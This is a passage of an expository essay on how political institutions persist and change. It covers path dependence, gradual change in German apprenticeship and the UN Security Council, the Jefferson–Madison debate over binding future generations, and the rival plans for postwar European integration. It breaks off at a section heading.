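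Pierson's main objection is that an institution's usefulness may not explain why it exists. It may have arisen by accident or for a reason that disappeared long ago, and only historical research can establish which. He points to the US Senate, which the founders designed to protect the states. State legislatures chose the senators and expected them to act as delegates. Over the nineteenth century, senators gradually freed themselves from the legislatures' oversight, and the states had already lost most of their control by the time the Seventeenth Amendment let voters elect senators in 1913.

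An intergovernmentalist could answer that state legislatures ratified the amendment, so they must have stopped wanting the old arrangement. Pierson objects to this kind of answer because an analyst who already knows the outcome can almost always find preferences that fit it. If a government accepted something it had opposed, the analyst can suppose that its partners compensated it elsewhere. Pierson compares intergovernmentalist accounts to a photograph, and thinks only a film would show governments losing control between negotiations.

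### Power without increasing returns

Political scientists took the idea of increasing returns from economics. In the working paper *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Herman Schwartz objects that they often assert increasing returns in politics without showing them. A case study may establish that an institution lasted and that some group benefited from it. But if that group remained powerful throughout, its power is enough to explain why the institution lasted.

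Railway gauge is a well-demonstrated case of path dependence. According to EH.Net's *Path Dependence*, none of the original gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use, yet George Stephenson's standard gauge persists. New track has to fit the existing wheels, new wheels have to fit the existing track, and railways almost never replace both at once. Anyone can check this mechanism, and it would work even if no powerful company favoured the gauge. Few studies of political institutions identify a mechanism as clearly.

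Schwartz's objection is harder to apply when the institution is the source of the power. Hanrieder attributes the survival of the World Health Organization's regional structure to "power-driven path dependence". The regional directors were powerful because that structure gave them control of budgets and appointments, and without it they would have been ordinary health officials. This makes it hard for a sceptic to accept the role of power while rejecting path dependence. By contrast, if a landowning class defends an old constitution but is rich enough to dominate under almost any constitution, the founding choice explains little. So it helps to ask how much power the defenders would keep if the institution disappeared.

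Pierson's 2000 paper offers most of a reply to this objection. He treats self-reinforcing power as a form of path dependence, which answers part of the objection but also makes his theory harder to distinguish from the power-based view. He then questions whether competition and learning remove bad arrangements as they are supposed to.

Competition between political institutions is usually weak. Pierson makes exceptions for elections and international relations, and the second matters here because Moravcsik's theory is about states. But competition between states differs from competition between institutions. France and Germany, for example, may be rivals while both belong to the only body that can set a particular rule for them.

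The economist Oliver Williamson argued that once people understand an unintended consequence, they will anticipate it and redesign the organisation accordingly. That may be true of a firm whose owners can reorganise it at will, but a government whose partners have vetoes can act on what it learns only if they let it. Reform is also difficult because the costs of switching usually come at once and the benefits later, so a politician who had to find the 63 units might be out of office before the 1,400 arrived.

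When a partner uses its veto, it is defending an interest, so a sceptic can fairly say that interests still explain the result. But the partner's interest prevails because someone earlier agreed to give it a veto.

### When power shifts and the institution stays

The two sides differ most over cases where an institution's founders lose power but its rules stay the same. Intergovernmentalists expect the rules to change soon after power shifts. Newly powerful states should demand better terms at the next negotiation, and can threaten to leave or to hold up other business. If they don't demand better terms, an intergovernmentalist will suspect that they are doing well under the old rules, or that changing them would not be worth the trouble. Historical institutionalists expect long delays, during which the newly powerful adapt to rules they would not have chosen.

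The United Nations Security Council seems to support the historical institutionalists. Its five permanent members are those named in 1945, and changing the list requires ratification by two thirds of all UN members, including all five. An amendment that took effect in 1965 added four temporary seats, but India, Japan and Germany still have no permanent seat. Intergovernmentalists can reply that the five want to keep their privileges and have the legal means to do so. But Britain and France have those means because of a decision made in 1945, and would probably struggle to win them now. The case still does not establish path dependence in the narrow sense, because the amendment rule was just as strict at the start.

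A fairer test would compare similar shifts in power at different ages of an institution. Suppose a shift makes revision worth 10 units to the governments that want it. The burden of changing the rules is 6 units at first and rises by 1 every five years as people adapt to them. Revision is then worthwhile only if the shift comes within the first twenty years. If the burden stays at 6, revision is worthwhile whenever the shift comes. Historical institutionalists therefore expect older institutions to change less in response to the same pressure, whereas the theory of rational design gives no general reason for age to matter.

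An intergovernmentalist might explain even this result by saying that people who have adapted to a rule acquire an interest in keeping it. The disagreement would then be about where interests come from. In the rational choice models that E-International Relations describes, past investments do not matter when someone compares future options. Historical institutionalists think that preferences depend heavily on how far each option departs from the existing arrangement. If they are right, two countries with similar economies and strength should want different things when one has lived under a rule for forty years and the other has just joined. Testing this would require evidence of what each government wanted before the bargaining began, because an analyst who infers their aims from the outcome will always find that the strongest got their way.

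## The view that institutions change gradually while their form stays the same

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen use the history of the British House of Lords to argue that an institution can survive and still be transformed. The House dates from the thirteenth century. The Labour Party wanted to abolish it from the party's foundation in 1900 but never did, despite several chances. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary peers around the end of the twentieth century. By 2006 the chamber, once an assembly of landowners, had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

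James Mahoney, Kathleen Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck think that most institutional change happens gradually, while the institution's form stays the same. They reject the view that rules either stay locked in or collapse in a war or revolution. In their introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen complain that researchers understate change or treat it all as minor adjustment.

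On this view, rules favour some people over others, so the losers keep looking for chances to change how the rules work. They usually find some, because no rule can cover every situation and the people who apply a rule are often not the ones who wrote it. In 1964 the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and deliberately made it weak. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the judges' broad readings of the law produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

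### Four kinds of gradual change

Displacement means that new rules replace old ones. It can happen suddenly or over decades, as when market institutions in China gradually drew people away from state-run ones.

Layering means adding new rules on top of or beside old ones. European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, but they added voluntary private schemes, which they hoped would matter more over time.

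In drift, the rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances change. Japan's Liberal Democrats stayed dominant partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the cities as voters moved there.

Conversion also leaves the rules unchanged, but people use them for new purposes. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several states", and reformers used this clause to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s.

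Mahoney and Thelen expect the way an institution changes to depend on how easily its defenders can block change and how much room its rules leave for interpretation or lax enforcement.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Layering | Drift |
| Weak vetoes | Displacement | Conversion |

If an institution's defenders have strong vetoes, reformers can't replace its rules. Mahoney and Thelen think reformers will also struggle to apply the rules in a new way, since a veto can block new uses of a rule as well as changes to its text. But a veto is less useful against an addition that leaves the old rule unchanged, and it can't force anyone to update a rule that is losing its effect. When vetoes are weak, reformers can use a vague rule differently but have to replace a precise one.

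### How German unions came to help run a system meant to weaken them

Thelen's main case is German apprenticeship. According to Thelen (2003), in *Institutions and Social Change*, a liberal law of 1869 let anyone open a craft workshop and take apprentices. In 1897 the imperial government made artisans join regional handicraft chambers, which could limit the number of apprentices, fix the length of their training and bar firms that trained them badly. Thelen argues that the government wanted a healthy class of small master craftsmen to counter the labour movement. The Social Democrats opposed the 1897 law, and the unions had no part in it.

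The law nevertheless shaped the unions. British craft unions tried to restrict apprenticeships to keep skilled labour scarce. German unions had little hope of doing this because the chambers already controlled certification, which was one reason skilled workers joined industry-wide unions. Many of these members had earned their own certificates under the system. In 1919 the unions asked to help run it rather than abolish it, and they wanted more firms to train apprentices. Swedish unions, by contrast, preferred training in schools. If Thelen is right, the 1897 law had changed what German unions wanted, and an analyst who took their interests as given would miss this.

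Large machine builders thought their training was better than the artisans', but they could not certify it, so many parents preferred a craft apprenticeship for their sons. In 1908 the industry's associations set up a committee on technical education, known as DATSCH, which in the 1920s drew up standard trade descriptions and training courses. Thelen treats this as layering, since an industrial system grew up beside the craft one. A national law covering both failed in the Weimar Republic, mainly because artisans and heavy industry opposed it.

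The Nazis destroyed the unions and then, needing skilled workers for rearmament, gave industry's chambers the same power to certify training that the artisans' chambers had. The number of apprentices taking the industrial exam rose from just under 24,000 in 1937 to more than 110,000 in 1939. After the war, employers' chambers restarted apprenticeships with little debate. Union officials, some of whom had trained under the system, defended it against an American report that criticised its reliance on cheap apprentice labour. A 1969 law gave unions a stronger voice in setting training standards. In 1984 the metalworkers' union and the employers agreed on new descriptions for every trade in their industry, even though the industry had its biggest strike since the war at about the same time.

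Throughout, firms trained young people on the job, and chambers with compulsory membership supervised the training and certified the results. But the artisans lost their monopoly, and national standards replaced unsystematic local practice. The system began as a measure against organised labour and became one of the main supports of cooperation between unions and employers. Employers still kept more power than unions, since changes that affect a chamber's finances must go to its full assembly, where unions have no seats.

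The historian David Meskill disputes parts of this account. Following earlier work by Hal Hansen, he argues in *Punctuated Equilibria* (2013) that economic motives shaped the final form of the 1897 law. Apprentices had been leaving early and masters had been using them as cheap labour, and a certificate that other employers recognised gave both sides a reason to complete the training. If he is right, the system's purpose changed less than Thelen suggests, although Meskill accepts that some officials had conservative political aims.

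Meskill also finds that the system grew in three bursts, in 1907–12, 1925–29 and 1934–39. Together they cover 17 of the 43 years from 1897 to 1939, too large a share to be brief interruptions of a long stable period. The revolution of 1918 set off no such burst, though the third began soon after the Nazis took power. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that change was steady, but it doesn't undermine Thelen's claim that the change took place inside an institution that survived.

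### Abstention and peacekeeping at the United Nations

The veto in the UN Security Council changed in a similar way. Article 27 of the Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for decisions on matters of substance. Read literally, this means all five must vote in favour, so an abstention would block a resolution just as a vote against would.

In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a UN Security Council resolution to investigate Franco's Spain. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said this should not set a precedent, but the Council treated the resolution as adopted, and other permanent members soon abstained in the same way. The practice benefited all of them because they could show disapproval without taking the blame for blocking a decision. Article 27 of the UN Charter also gave the practice some support. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes,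 so the drafters evidently thought some decisions could pass without the votes of all five permanent members.

The Security Council continued to not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto even after states amended the article on voting. When they enlarged the Council in 1965, they raised the number of votes needed from seven to nine but kept the phrase about concurring votes. South Africa later challenged a resolution on Namibia because two permanent members had abstained. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1971, citing the Council's long and consistent practice, which UN members had generally accepted.

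The new reading had more effect after the enlargement. The original Council had six temporary members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution, so at least one permanent member had to vote in favour. Since 1965 it has had ten temporary members and needed nine votes, so a resolution can pass even if all five permanent members abstain. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference although four permanent members abstained and China did not take part in the vote.

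UN peacekeeping developed without any provision in the Charter. The Charter provided for peaceful settlement of disputes and for military enforcement with troops that members would promise in advance, but governments never concluded the agreements to supply them. In 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed Security Council action over their attack on Egypt, the General Assembly sent a lightly armed force to supervise the ceasefire with Egypt's consent. Dag Hammarskjöld, then secretary-general, is said to have placed such missions in "Chapter Six and a Half" of the Charter, between settlement and enforcement. The UN has run about seventy peacekeeping missions since 1948, including the early observer missions.

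The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for some of these missions, which they considered unlawful. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs were legitimate UN expenses, but both governments still refused to pay. A new practice can become lawful even though the organisation cannot make a powerful member support it.

### What would count against the theory

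If stability counts as adaptation and every change counts as gradual, no history could prove the theory wrong. Rixen and Viola object that Thelen's early version covers almost any institutional development and offers no falsifiable hypotheses about when layering or conversion will occur. Herrigel (2006) makes a similar complaint in *The Political Economy of Skills*, a review of Thelen's book on training, and notes that Pierson shares it. Mahoney and Thelen's later scheme partly answers these objections by predicting where each kind of change will be rare.

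Abstention at the Security Council fits that scheme poorly. Each permanent member can block a Charter amendment, and together they could easily have stopped the new practice, so this looks like conversion despite some of the strongest vetoes anywhere. Probably none of them wanted to stop it. Peacekeeping fits better, since its supporters added something new when vetoes blocked the official route. Predicting what will happen therefore requires knowing what the veto holders want as well as how many vetoes there are.

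It also matters whose consent a new reading requires. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, but a majority of the Supreme Court can change how the commerce clause applies. A more useful version of the theory would compare the consent needed to change a text with the consent needed to reinterpret it. Conversion should be more common where consent to reinterpret is much easier to get, and finding that it isn't would count against the theory.

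Researchers also need to fix the labels in advance. Thelen calls the unions' entry into German training conversion, while Herrigel gives the 1969 law that formally included them as an example of layering. Under Mahoney and Thelen's definitions, conversion introduces no new rules, but the 1969 law did. If researchers can choose the label after they know the outcome, they will rarely detect a failed prediction.

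The broader claim, that most change is gradual, is harder to test. It would fail if most major changes in a large sample of institutions, chosen without regard to whether they lasted, came from collapse and replacement. Studies of the House of Lords or German apprenticeship can't provide this evidence, since researchers chose those institutions partly because they survived.

There is better evidence that the surviving form matters. In Herrigel's summary of Thelen's comparison, Germany and Japan kept a clear distinction between artisans and industrial workers, and unions and employers there did not fight over who controlled training. In Britain and the United States they did, and training deteriorated. Four countries is a small sample, and they differed in other ways, but the pattern is hard to explain if early institutions have no lasting effect once people use them differently. Thelen also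 accepts that increasing returns explain part of the German system's survival. Her theory therefore limits, more than it contradicts, the claim that early choices entrench themselves. The founders of 1897 influenced how Germans would train much more than who would benefit.

### What reinterpretation cannot reach

The change to the veto took no formal amendment because governments could read "concurring votes" in two ways, but enlarging the Security Council in 1965 did require one, since a phrase like "fifteen members" has only one meaning.

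A list of named members is almost as hard to change through practice. The UN Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's representative in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991, both without an amendment. Practice could therefore settle who represented a listed state or succeeded to its seat, but it could not give a seat to India, which has no plausible claim to be any of the five.

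At the International Monetary Fund, a member's votes depend mainly on its quota, or financial share, and changing the quotas requires 85 per cent of the total vote. The United States has more than 15 per cent, so it can block any change alone. In 2010 members agreed to shift more than 6 per cent of the quotas towards emerging economies and other under-represented countries, but this took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

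Precise rules of this kind are still subject to drift. The five permanent members were about one in ten of the UN's members in 1945 and are about one in 39 today, though the list itself is unchanged. This fits poorly with Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, which associates drift with rules that leave much room for interpretation. Their Japanese example also fits poorly, since a fixed allocation of seats leaves little to interpret. Founders who write a number into a treaty can largely protect it from reinterpretation, but they cannot stop its effect from changing as circumstances change.

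## The dispute over whether founders should bind their successors

Founders can make some rules very hard for later generations to change. In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison to ask whether founders have any right to do this, a question he believed nobody had yet raised. Jefferson was the American minister to France, where an assembly was drafting the country's first constitution, and Madison had helped write the American one. Jefferson's premise was less original than he thought. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls much of the letter commonplace for its time. But Jefferson drew an unusually exact conclusion from the premise, and Madison's reply is still among the best answers.

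### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the claim that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argues that when a man dies, his land returns to society, and his children or creditors may get it only because their society has a law that gives it to them. A whole generation has no society above it to make such a law, so in Jefferson's view one generation is to the next as one independent nation is to another, and it cannot leave its debts to its successors.

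To find out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined people all born on the same day, who come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real people come of age and die continuously, so he asked instead when most of the adults alive at the time of the contract would be dead.

Jefferson took a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at 23,994 deaths. If that many people are born every year and die at those ages, the population stays at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of these adults will be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. The figure is much lower than 34 because most adults are well past 21. Since new adults replace the dead ones, about half the electorate by then never agreed to the contract. The number depends on how long people live. If everyone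 survived to exactly 80, the same method would give about 30 years.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician whom Jefferson knew in Paris, published almost the same calculation in 1789. His result was about 20 years if people come of age at 21 and 18 years if at 25. McLean (2009), in *Thomas Jefferson, James Madison, probability and constitutions*, finds the two passages so close that the men probably worked together. Condorcet also explained that a majority matters because people who vote against a law have still agreed to accept the majority's decision. The law therefore has a kind of unanimous consent as long as the people of that time remain the majority.

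Jefferson illustrated the injustice with a hypothetical loan from Genoa to the French under Louis XV, who would pay no interest for 19 years, after which France would pay 12.5 per cent a year for ever. The lenders would lose little, because at 5 per cent interest an unpaid debt grows about two and a half times in 19 years, and 5 per cent of the larger sum is roughly 12.5 per cent of the original. The borrowers could spend everything and leave the whole cost to people who had no say.

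Jefferson argued that every constitution and ordinary law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right". He expected the reply that later generations can repeal what they dislike, but rejected it because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. He concluded that a law with an end date is easier to manage than one that needs repealing. Veto players can keep a permanent law in force by blocking its repeal, but if a law lapses, they can only block its renewal.

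In an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval, Jefferson wanted the constitution to provide an opportunity for revision every 19 or 20 years, a much milder demand than his earlier call for automatic expiry. He mocked people who treated constitutions as too sacred to touch, but added that he did not favour frequent and untried changes.

### Madison's ledger

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), answered separately for debts, ordinary laws and constitutions.

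Madison pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. He argued that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state, so they owe something for using what their predecessors built. A country may also borrow to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations. Madison thought the existing American debt, which came from the war of independence, had perhaps been incurred mainly for posterity. His test was whether successors owe more than they have received. Jefferson's example of the Genoese loan fails this test and the war debt plausibly passes, but Jefferson's rule would cancel whatever remained of either after 19 years. However, founders usually estimate the benefits to their successors themselves, and may overvalue them.

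Madison objected to the automatic expiry of ordinary laws on practical grounds. Most property rights depend on legislation, so they would all lapse together unless the legislature renewed them in time. As the date approached, property would lose value, people would have less reason to work steadily, and the shrewd would profit at the expense of everyone else. In answer to Jefferson's point about repeal, Madison argued that the obstacles that protect a bad law from repeal would equally prevent the renewal of a good one, so neither letting laws stand nor letting them expire is neutral. Jefferson worried more about oppression that nobody could end, while Madison worried more about a gap in which no law applied.

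James Madison feared a gap in authority most of all for constitutions, because a government that needed fresh approval by a fixed date might have no authority if the approval came late. He also expected regular revision to create factions that would not otherwise exist.

Madison answered Jefferson's premise about consent by appealing to tacit assent, which he thought one could infer wherever people did not positively object. He argued that majority rule itself requires agreement, so without tacit assent, no vote could bind people who came of age until they had expressly accepted majority rule. This is a serious problem for Jefferson, because his 19-year limit assumes that a majority may bind a minority. But silence is poor evidence of consent when objecting is risky or hopeless, as it was in the Appalachian valley that John Gaventa studied. It is better evidence when the rule is easier to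 change.

Madison did not want to discard Jefferson's principle altogether. He hoped Congress would announce it as "a salutary curb" on unjust or unnecessary burdens, though he doubted it would.

### The case against frequent appeals to the people

*The Federalist 49*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 that most scholars attribute to Madison, had already criticised an earlier proposal of Jefferson's. Jefferson's draft constitution for Virginia would have let any two of the three branches, each by a two-thirds vote, call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it.

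Madison argued that every appeal to the people would imply that something was wrong with the government, and that frequent appeals would deprive it of the veneration that comes with age. He thought people hold an opinion more firmly when they believe many others share it, and more firmly still when it is old. Only "a nation of philosophers" could do without this support, in his view. Modern political scientists would recognise this as a form of increasing returns, but they use it to explain why institutions last, whereas Madison used it to argue for leaving them alone. A weakness of his argument is that bad institutions can also gain veneration as they age.

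He also worried about stirring up public passions. Americans had written their first constitutions in wartime, when danger and trust in their leaders suppressed ordinary quarrels, and he didn't expect such conditions to return. His main objection was that the appeals would not be fair. Legislators were numerous and well known in their districts, while judges and executive officials were few and remote. He expected the legislators to win the public argument, get themselves elected to the convention and then judge their own conduct.

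That objection is strong against a convention called to settle a quarrel between branches, but weaker against one that meets on a fixed date and has no dispute to judge. Madison also accepted that a "constitutional road to the decision of the people" should stay open for great and extraordinary occasions, so the two men disagreed more about how often to use it and what should trigger its use than about whether it should exist.

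### Holmes on rules that make choice possible

In the modern debate, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. His answer, as Kis (2009) describes it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that people cannot decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding. If the losers could reopen the voting rule after every vote, no vote would settle anything. By making the procedure hard to change, founders give their successors the ability to decide together, which they would otherwise lack.

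Holmes also argues, in his later book *Passions and Constraint*, that limits on officials' arbitrary power can make a state more effective, because they help it concentrate on specific problems and mobilise resources for common purposes. In a review, St. John stresses that Holmes defends restraints on majorities as instruments of democracy rather than by appeal to individual rights.

This supports a stable procedure, but it doesn't show how long the procedure should last or how hard it should be to change. A scheduled revision every 19 years would leave plenty of time for ordinary decisions between revisions. Automatic expiry is harder to reconcile with Holmes's argument, since the rules for adopting a replacement might expire with everything else.

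### Elster's second thoughts about Ulysses

Another common defence of constitutions, unlike Holmes's, assumes that people are sometimes unreasonable. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens but knows their song will lure him to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (2000) notes in *Ulysses Unbound* that Spinoza compared this to kings who tell their judges to disregard unlawful commands. Elster had revived the comparison in 1979 in *Ulysses and the Sirens*.

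Elster later decided that he had taken the idea of political self-binding too seriously. In the preface to his 2000 book, he credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that political actors only ever try to bind others, not themselves. Elster considers this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

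Elster's self-critical essay *Ulises revisitado* gives the example of Louis XVI, who in July 1789 massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The constitution of 1791 barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. He could not veto this restriction because his veto applied only to legislation, not to the constitution.

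Majorities can also bind future majorities without binding themselves. Suppose 51 per cent of a constituent assembly favour strong property rights but expect to lose public support. They can write those rights into the constitution and require a 67 per cent vote to remove them. Their side can then shrink to 34 per cent and still block repeal.

Elster adds that a person can hand his money to a bank that will not release it for a year, but a society has almost no outside body to enforce its commitments, apart from institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. He also withdrew his earlier claim that periodic elections are a way for voters to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness, since no electorate ever chose them for that purpose. A rule may have a useful restraining effect even if the people who made it had other motives, and Elster thinks this effect can sometimes explain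 why people keep the rule.

Some institutions really do restrain themselves, as Hungary's constituent assembly did in 1989–90 when it created a court with power to strike down parliament's own laws. Even then, it is not obvious whose judgment deserves protection. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. In the myth, the later Ulysses is under a spell. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose objections Kis reports, argues that a later majority that reads a right differently is usually not under a spell but disagreeing in good faith, and that the founders' majority has no better claim to speak for the community. He thinks a delay would be enough to deal with occasional panics. He also points out that the crew followed exact orders, whereas judges who apply abstract principles have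 to use their own judgment.

Kis answers that these objections would also apply to elected parliaments, which Waldron defends, because representatives too use their own judgment and may disagree with most citizens. He argues that reasonable people can bind themselves to one procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. That is a better defence than the story of Ulysses, but it depends on knowing which procedures work well, and founders have usually had little chance to find out.

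### Collingridge and the value of waiting

David Collingridge described a similar problem with new technologies in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *In-use and emerging technologies*). By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of economic and social life, so it is hard to control, and changing it is slow and expensive.

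The Collingridge dilemma, sometimes cited as a reason to regulate early, is equally a reason to be cautious about doing so, because early regulation may be mistaken and may itself become entrenched. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and reverse.

A two-period example shows how much keeping a choice open can be worth. Founders must choose between rule A and rule B. One will prove right and be worth 100 units, and the other will be worth nothing. Today they give A a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they commit permanently now, they choose A and can expect 60 units. If they wait until the second period, they will know which rule is right but will lose 15 units by using a makeshift arrangement in the meantime, so waiting is worth 85 units.

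The more confident the founders are, the less they gain by waiting. If they were 90 per cent sure of A, committing would be worth 90 and waiting would still be worth 85. Waiting is better when the loss from delay is less than the chance of error multiplied by the loss from error. In the original example, that product is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units.

They could also adopt A at once and replace it if it proves wrong. With a switching cost of 30, this is worth 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 88 units, slightly more than waiting. With a switching cost of 80, it is worth only 68. Adopting a rule early can therefore be the best choice if the switching cost stays low. Founders should be careful when estimating that cost, because under path dependence it rises after they choose.

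The example also assumes that founders will learn more by waiting, which may not be true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and it becomes embedded in society. The same is true of many institutions, so a limited trial may teach founders more than waiting would.

Delay can also be worse than committing because someone else may settle the matter first. Suppose there is a chance *q* that another party imposes its own choice during the wait, and that this choice is worth only 20 units to the founders. Waiting is then worth 85 − 80*q*, which falls below the 60 units from committing once *q* is above about 31 per cent. Something like this happened at the World Health Organization, whose founders put off absorbing the Pan American bureau, leaving it to happen "in due course". Meanwhile, the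 bureau's director raised the money to keep it independent.

Fear of being second can make everyone commit early. Two governments might each get 85 units if both waited. But if each thinks there is more than a 31 per cent chance that the other will commit first, each does better to commit, and both end up with 60 at most. An agreement to wait would then be worth at least 25 units to each, if they could trust it. A warning that others will commit first may therefore be true only because enough people believe it.

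### What founders can reasonably fix

A rule that restrains its own makers deserves more trust than one aimed at their rivals, because the makers bear some of the burden. But any rule that lasts for generations mostly restrains people who had no part in making it. For them, Madison's test, which requires that they gain more from the rule than they lose by it, is more useful than the story of Ulysses.

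Founders also have a better case for fixing procedures than for fixing outcomes. A rule about how parliament votes on taxes lets the next generation set them, while a permanent tax rate does not. The distinction is not always clear, though. The UN Charter's list of permanent Security Council members is formally part of a procedure, but it gives a veto to five particular states. A procedure that names who will hold power needs as much justification as a fixed outcome.

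How hard a rule is to change matters at least as much as what it covers. According to Elster, Sweden requires two successive parliaments to pass a constitutional amendment. Such a delay can keep a sudden panic from changing the constitution, but a lasting majority will still get its way. A two-thirds requirement can frustrate even a lasting majority. Germany's constitution puts certain basic principles beyond amendment, though the clause that protects them doesn't list itself among the things it protects.

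Even an absolute ban on constitutional change cannot rule out change by unconstitutional means. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal. He compared the French to lunatics who are best left untied because restraint might enrage them.

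## Whether the first steps decided the course of postwar Europe

Between 1948 and 1957, western European governments founded or planned at least eight organisations for cooperation. One of them, the European Economic Community, became the core of today's European Union, but the official history starts earlier, with the Coal and Steel Community of 1951. According to the European Commission's *Founding treaty of EU's predecessor turns 75* (2026), that community was an experiment that governments could gradually extend to the rest of the economy, and it paved the way for the later treaties. On this account, a decision about two industries set western Europe's course, but governments had other plans available at every stage and several times came close to choosing them.

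### Rival plans, 1948–1957

The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) began work in 1948 to share out American aid under the Marshall Plan. It had sixteen members and a secretariat that could not take decisions. Britain and France dominated the committee that set its agenda. The Council of Europe followed in 1949, with ten members, a committee of ministers and an assembly that could only give advice. That year, the western occupying powers also set up the International Authority for the Ruhr to supervise Germany's industrial heartland. Its board could limit production and decide by majority vote how much coal went abroad.

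On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France, West Germany and any other willing country place their coal and steel industries under a High Authority independent of governments. Jean Monnet, the head of French economic planning, had written the plan. The body would be supranational, meaning that no single member could block its decisions. Britain refused to join anything supranational, and most German, Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg leaders were reluctant to go ahead without Britain.

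The plan also divided the French. *Showing Ideas as Causes* (Parsons 2002) distinguishes three views of what France should do. Supporters of a "community" were willing to let a supranational body control French industry in exchange for control of Germany's, even if Britain stayed out. Confederalists wanted Britain as their main partner in broad, weak organisations, and would have dealt with coal and steel in the OEEC or the Council of Europe. Traditionalists relied on alliances and two-country deals, and wanted to keep the Ruhr Authority.

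Every party in the governing coalition had members of all three kinds. Parsons says that about a third of the coalition welcomed Schuman's plan, but his estimates for each party add up to roughly 112 of 413 deputies, which is closer to a quarter. Two of Schuman's fellow ministers secretly discussed with the British how to replace the plan with an OEEC scheme.

Schuman went ahead anyway, and he and Monnet kept most other French officials out of the negotiations. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty on 18 April 1951. Schuman then told deputies that he had already negotiated away the Ruhr controls, so they had to choose between the new community and no supervision of Germany. He won over other deputies with concessions on colonial policy, and by December he had a majority.

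By then the French government had made a second supranational proposal. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States pressed its allies to rearm West Germany. France proposed the European Defence Community, which would have put German units into a European army. The other governments would have preferred a simpler arrangement within NATO, and French confederalists wanted a looser organisation that included Britain. The French coalition collapsed over church schools and social policy two months before the six signed the defence treaty in May 1952. More than fifty Socialists who disliked the treaty were now in opposition and had no reason to support the government.

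The French National Assembly rejected the European army in August 1954. The Socialists split 50 for and 53 against, the Radicals and their allies 41 for and 44 against, and the conservative Independents 66 for and 28 against. Gaullists and Communists, who opposed the treaty as blocs, decided the result. Within weeks, Britain and the six had drafted a confederal substitute, the Western European Union, with a council of ministers and an advisory assembly. West Germany also joined NATO. Almost everyone thought the supranational experiment was over.

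When the six foreign ministers met at Messina in Sicily in June 1955, they had all three kinds of plan to consider. Britain favoured the Western European Union for arms and the OEEC for trade and atomic energy. Bilateral agreements still governed much of European trade, which had still grown quickly. Monnet wanted an atomic energy community, later called Euratom, while the Dutch foreign minister, Jan Willem Beyen, proposed a common market for all goods.

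The French foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, had instructions not even to discuss the common market, but he agreed to a study of every proposal and suggested that Belgium's Paul-Henri Spaak, the keenest supporter of a community at the meeting, run it. When the technical talks stalled, the heads of delegation sent their officials away and let Spaak's aides write the report. Most French ministries disliked the result. In July 1956 the business representatives on France's Economic Council voted unanimously to move the talks to the OEEC.

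President René Coty rescued the plan by unexpectedly appointing the Socialist leader Guy Mollet as prime minister. A centre-left alliance had narrowly won the French election in January 1956, and most people expected its most popular leader, the confederalist Pierre Mendès France, to get the post. Coty chose Mollet partly because Mollet opposed independence for Algeria and partly because both men favoured a community. Mollet's team persuaded farmers' organisations that the common market would bring them long-term export contracts. In November Mollet gave up his main objections to automatic tariff cuts, and the six signed the Rome treaties in March 1957. The treaties created Euratom, which became little more than a small research pool, and the European Economic Community, whose members would remove tariffs between themselves in fixed stages.

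### Haas, Milward and Moravcsik

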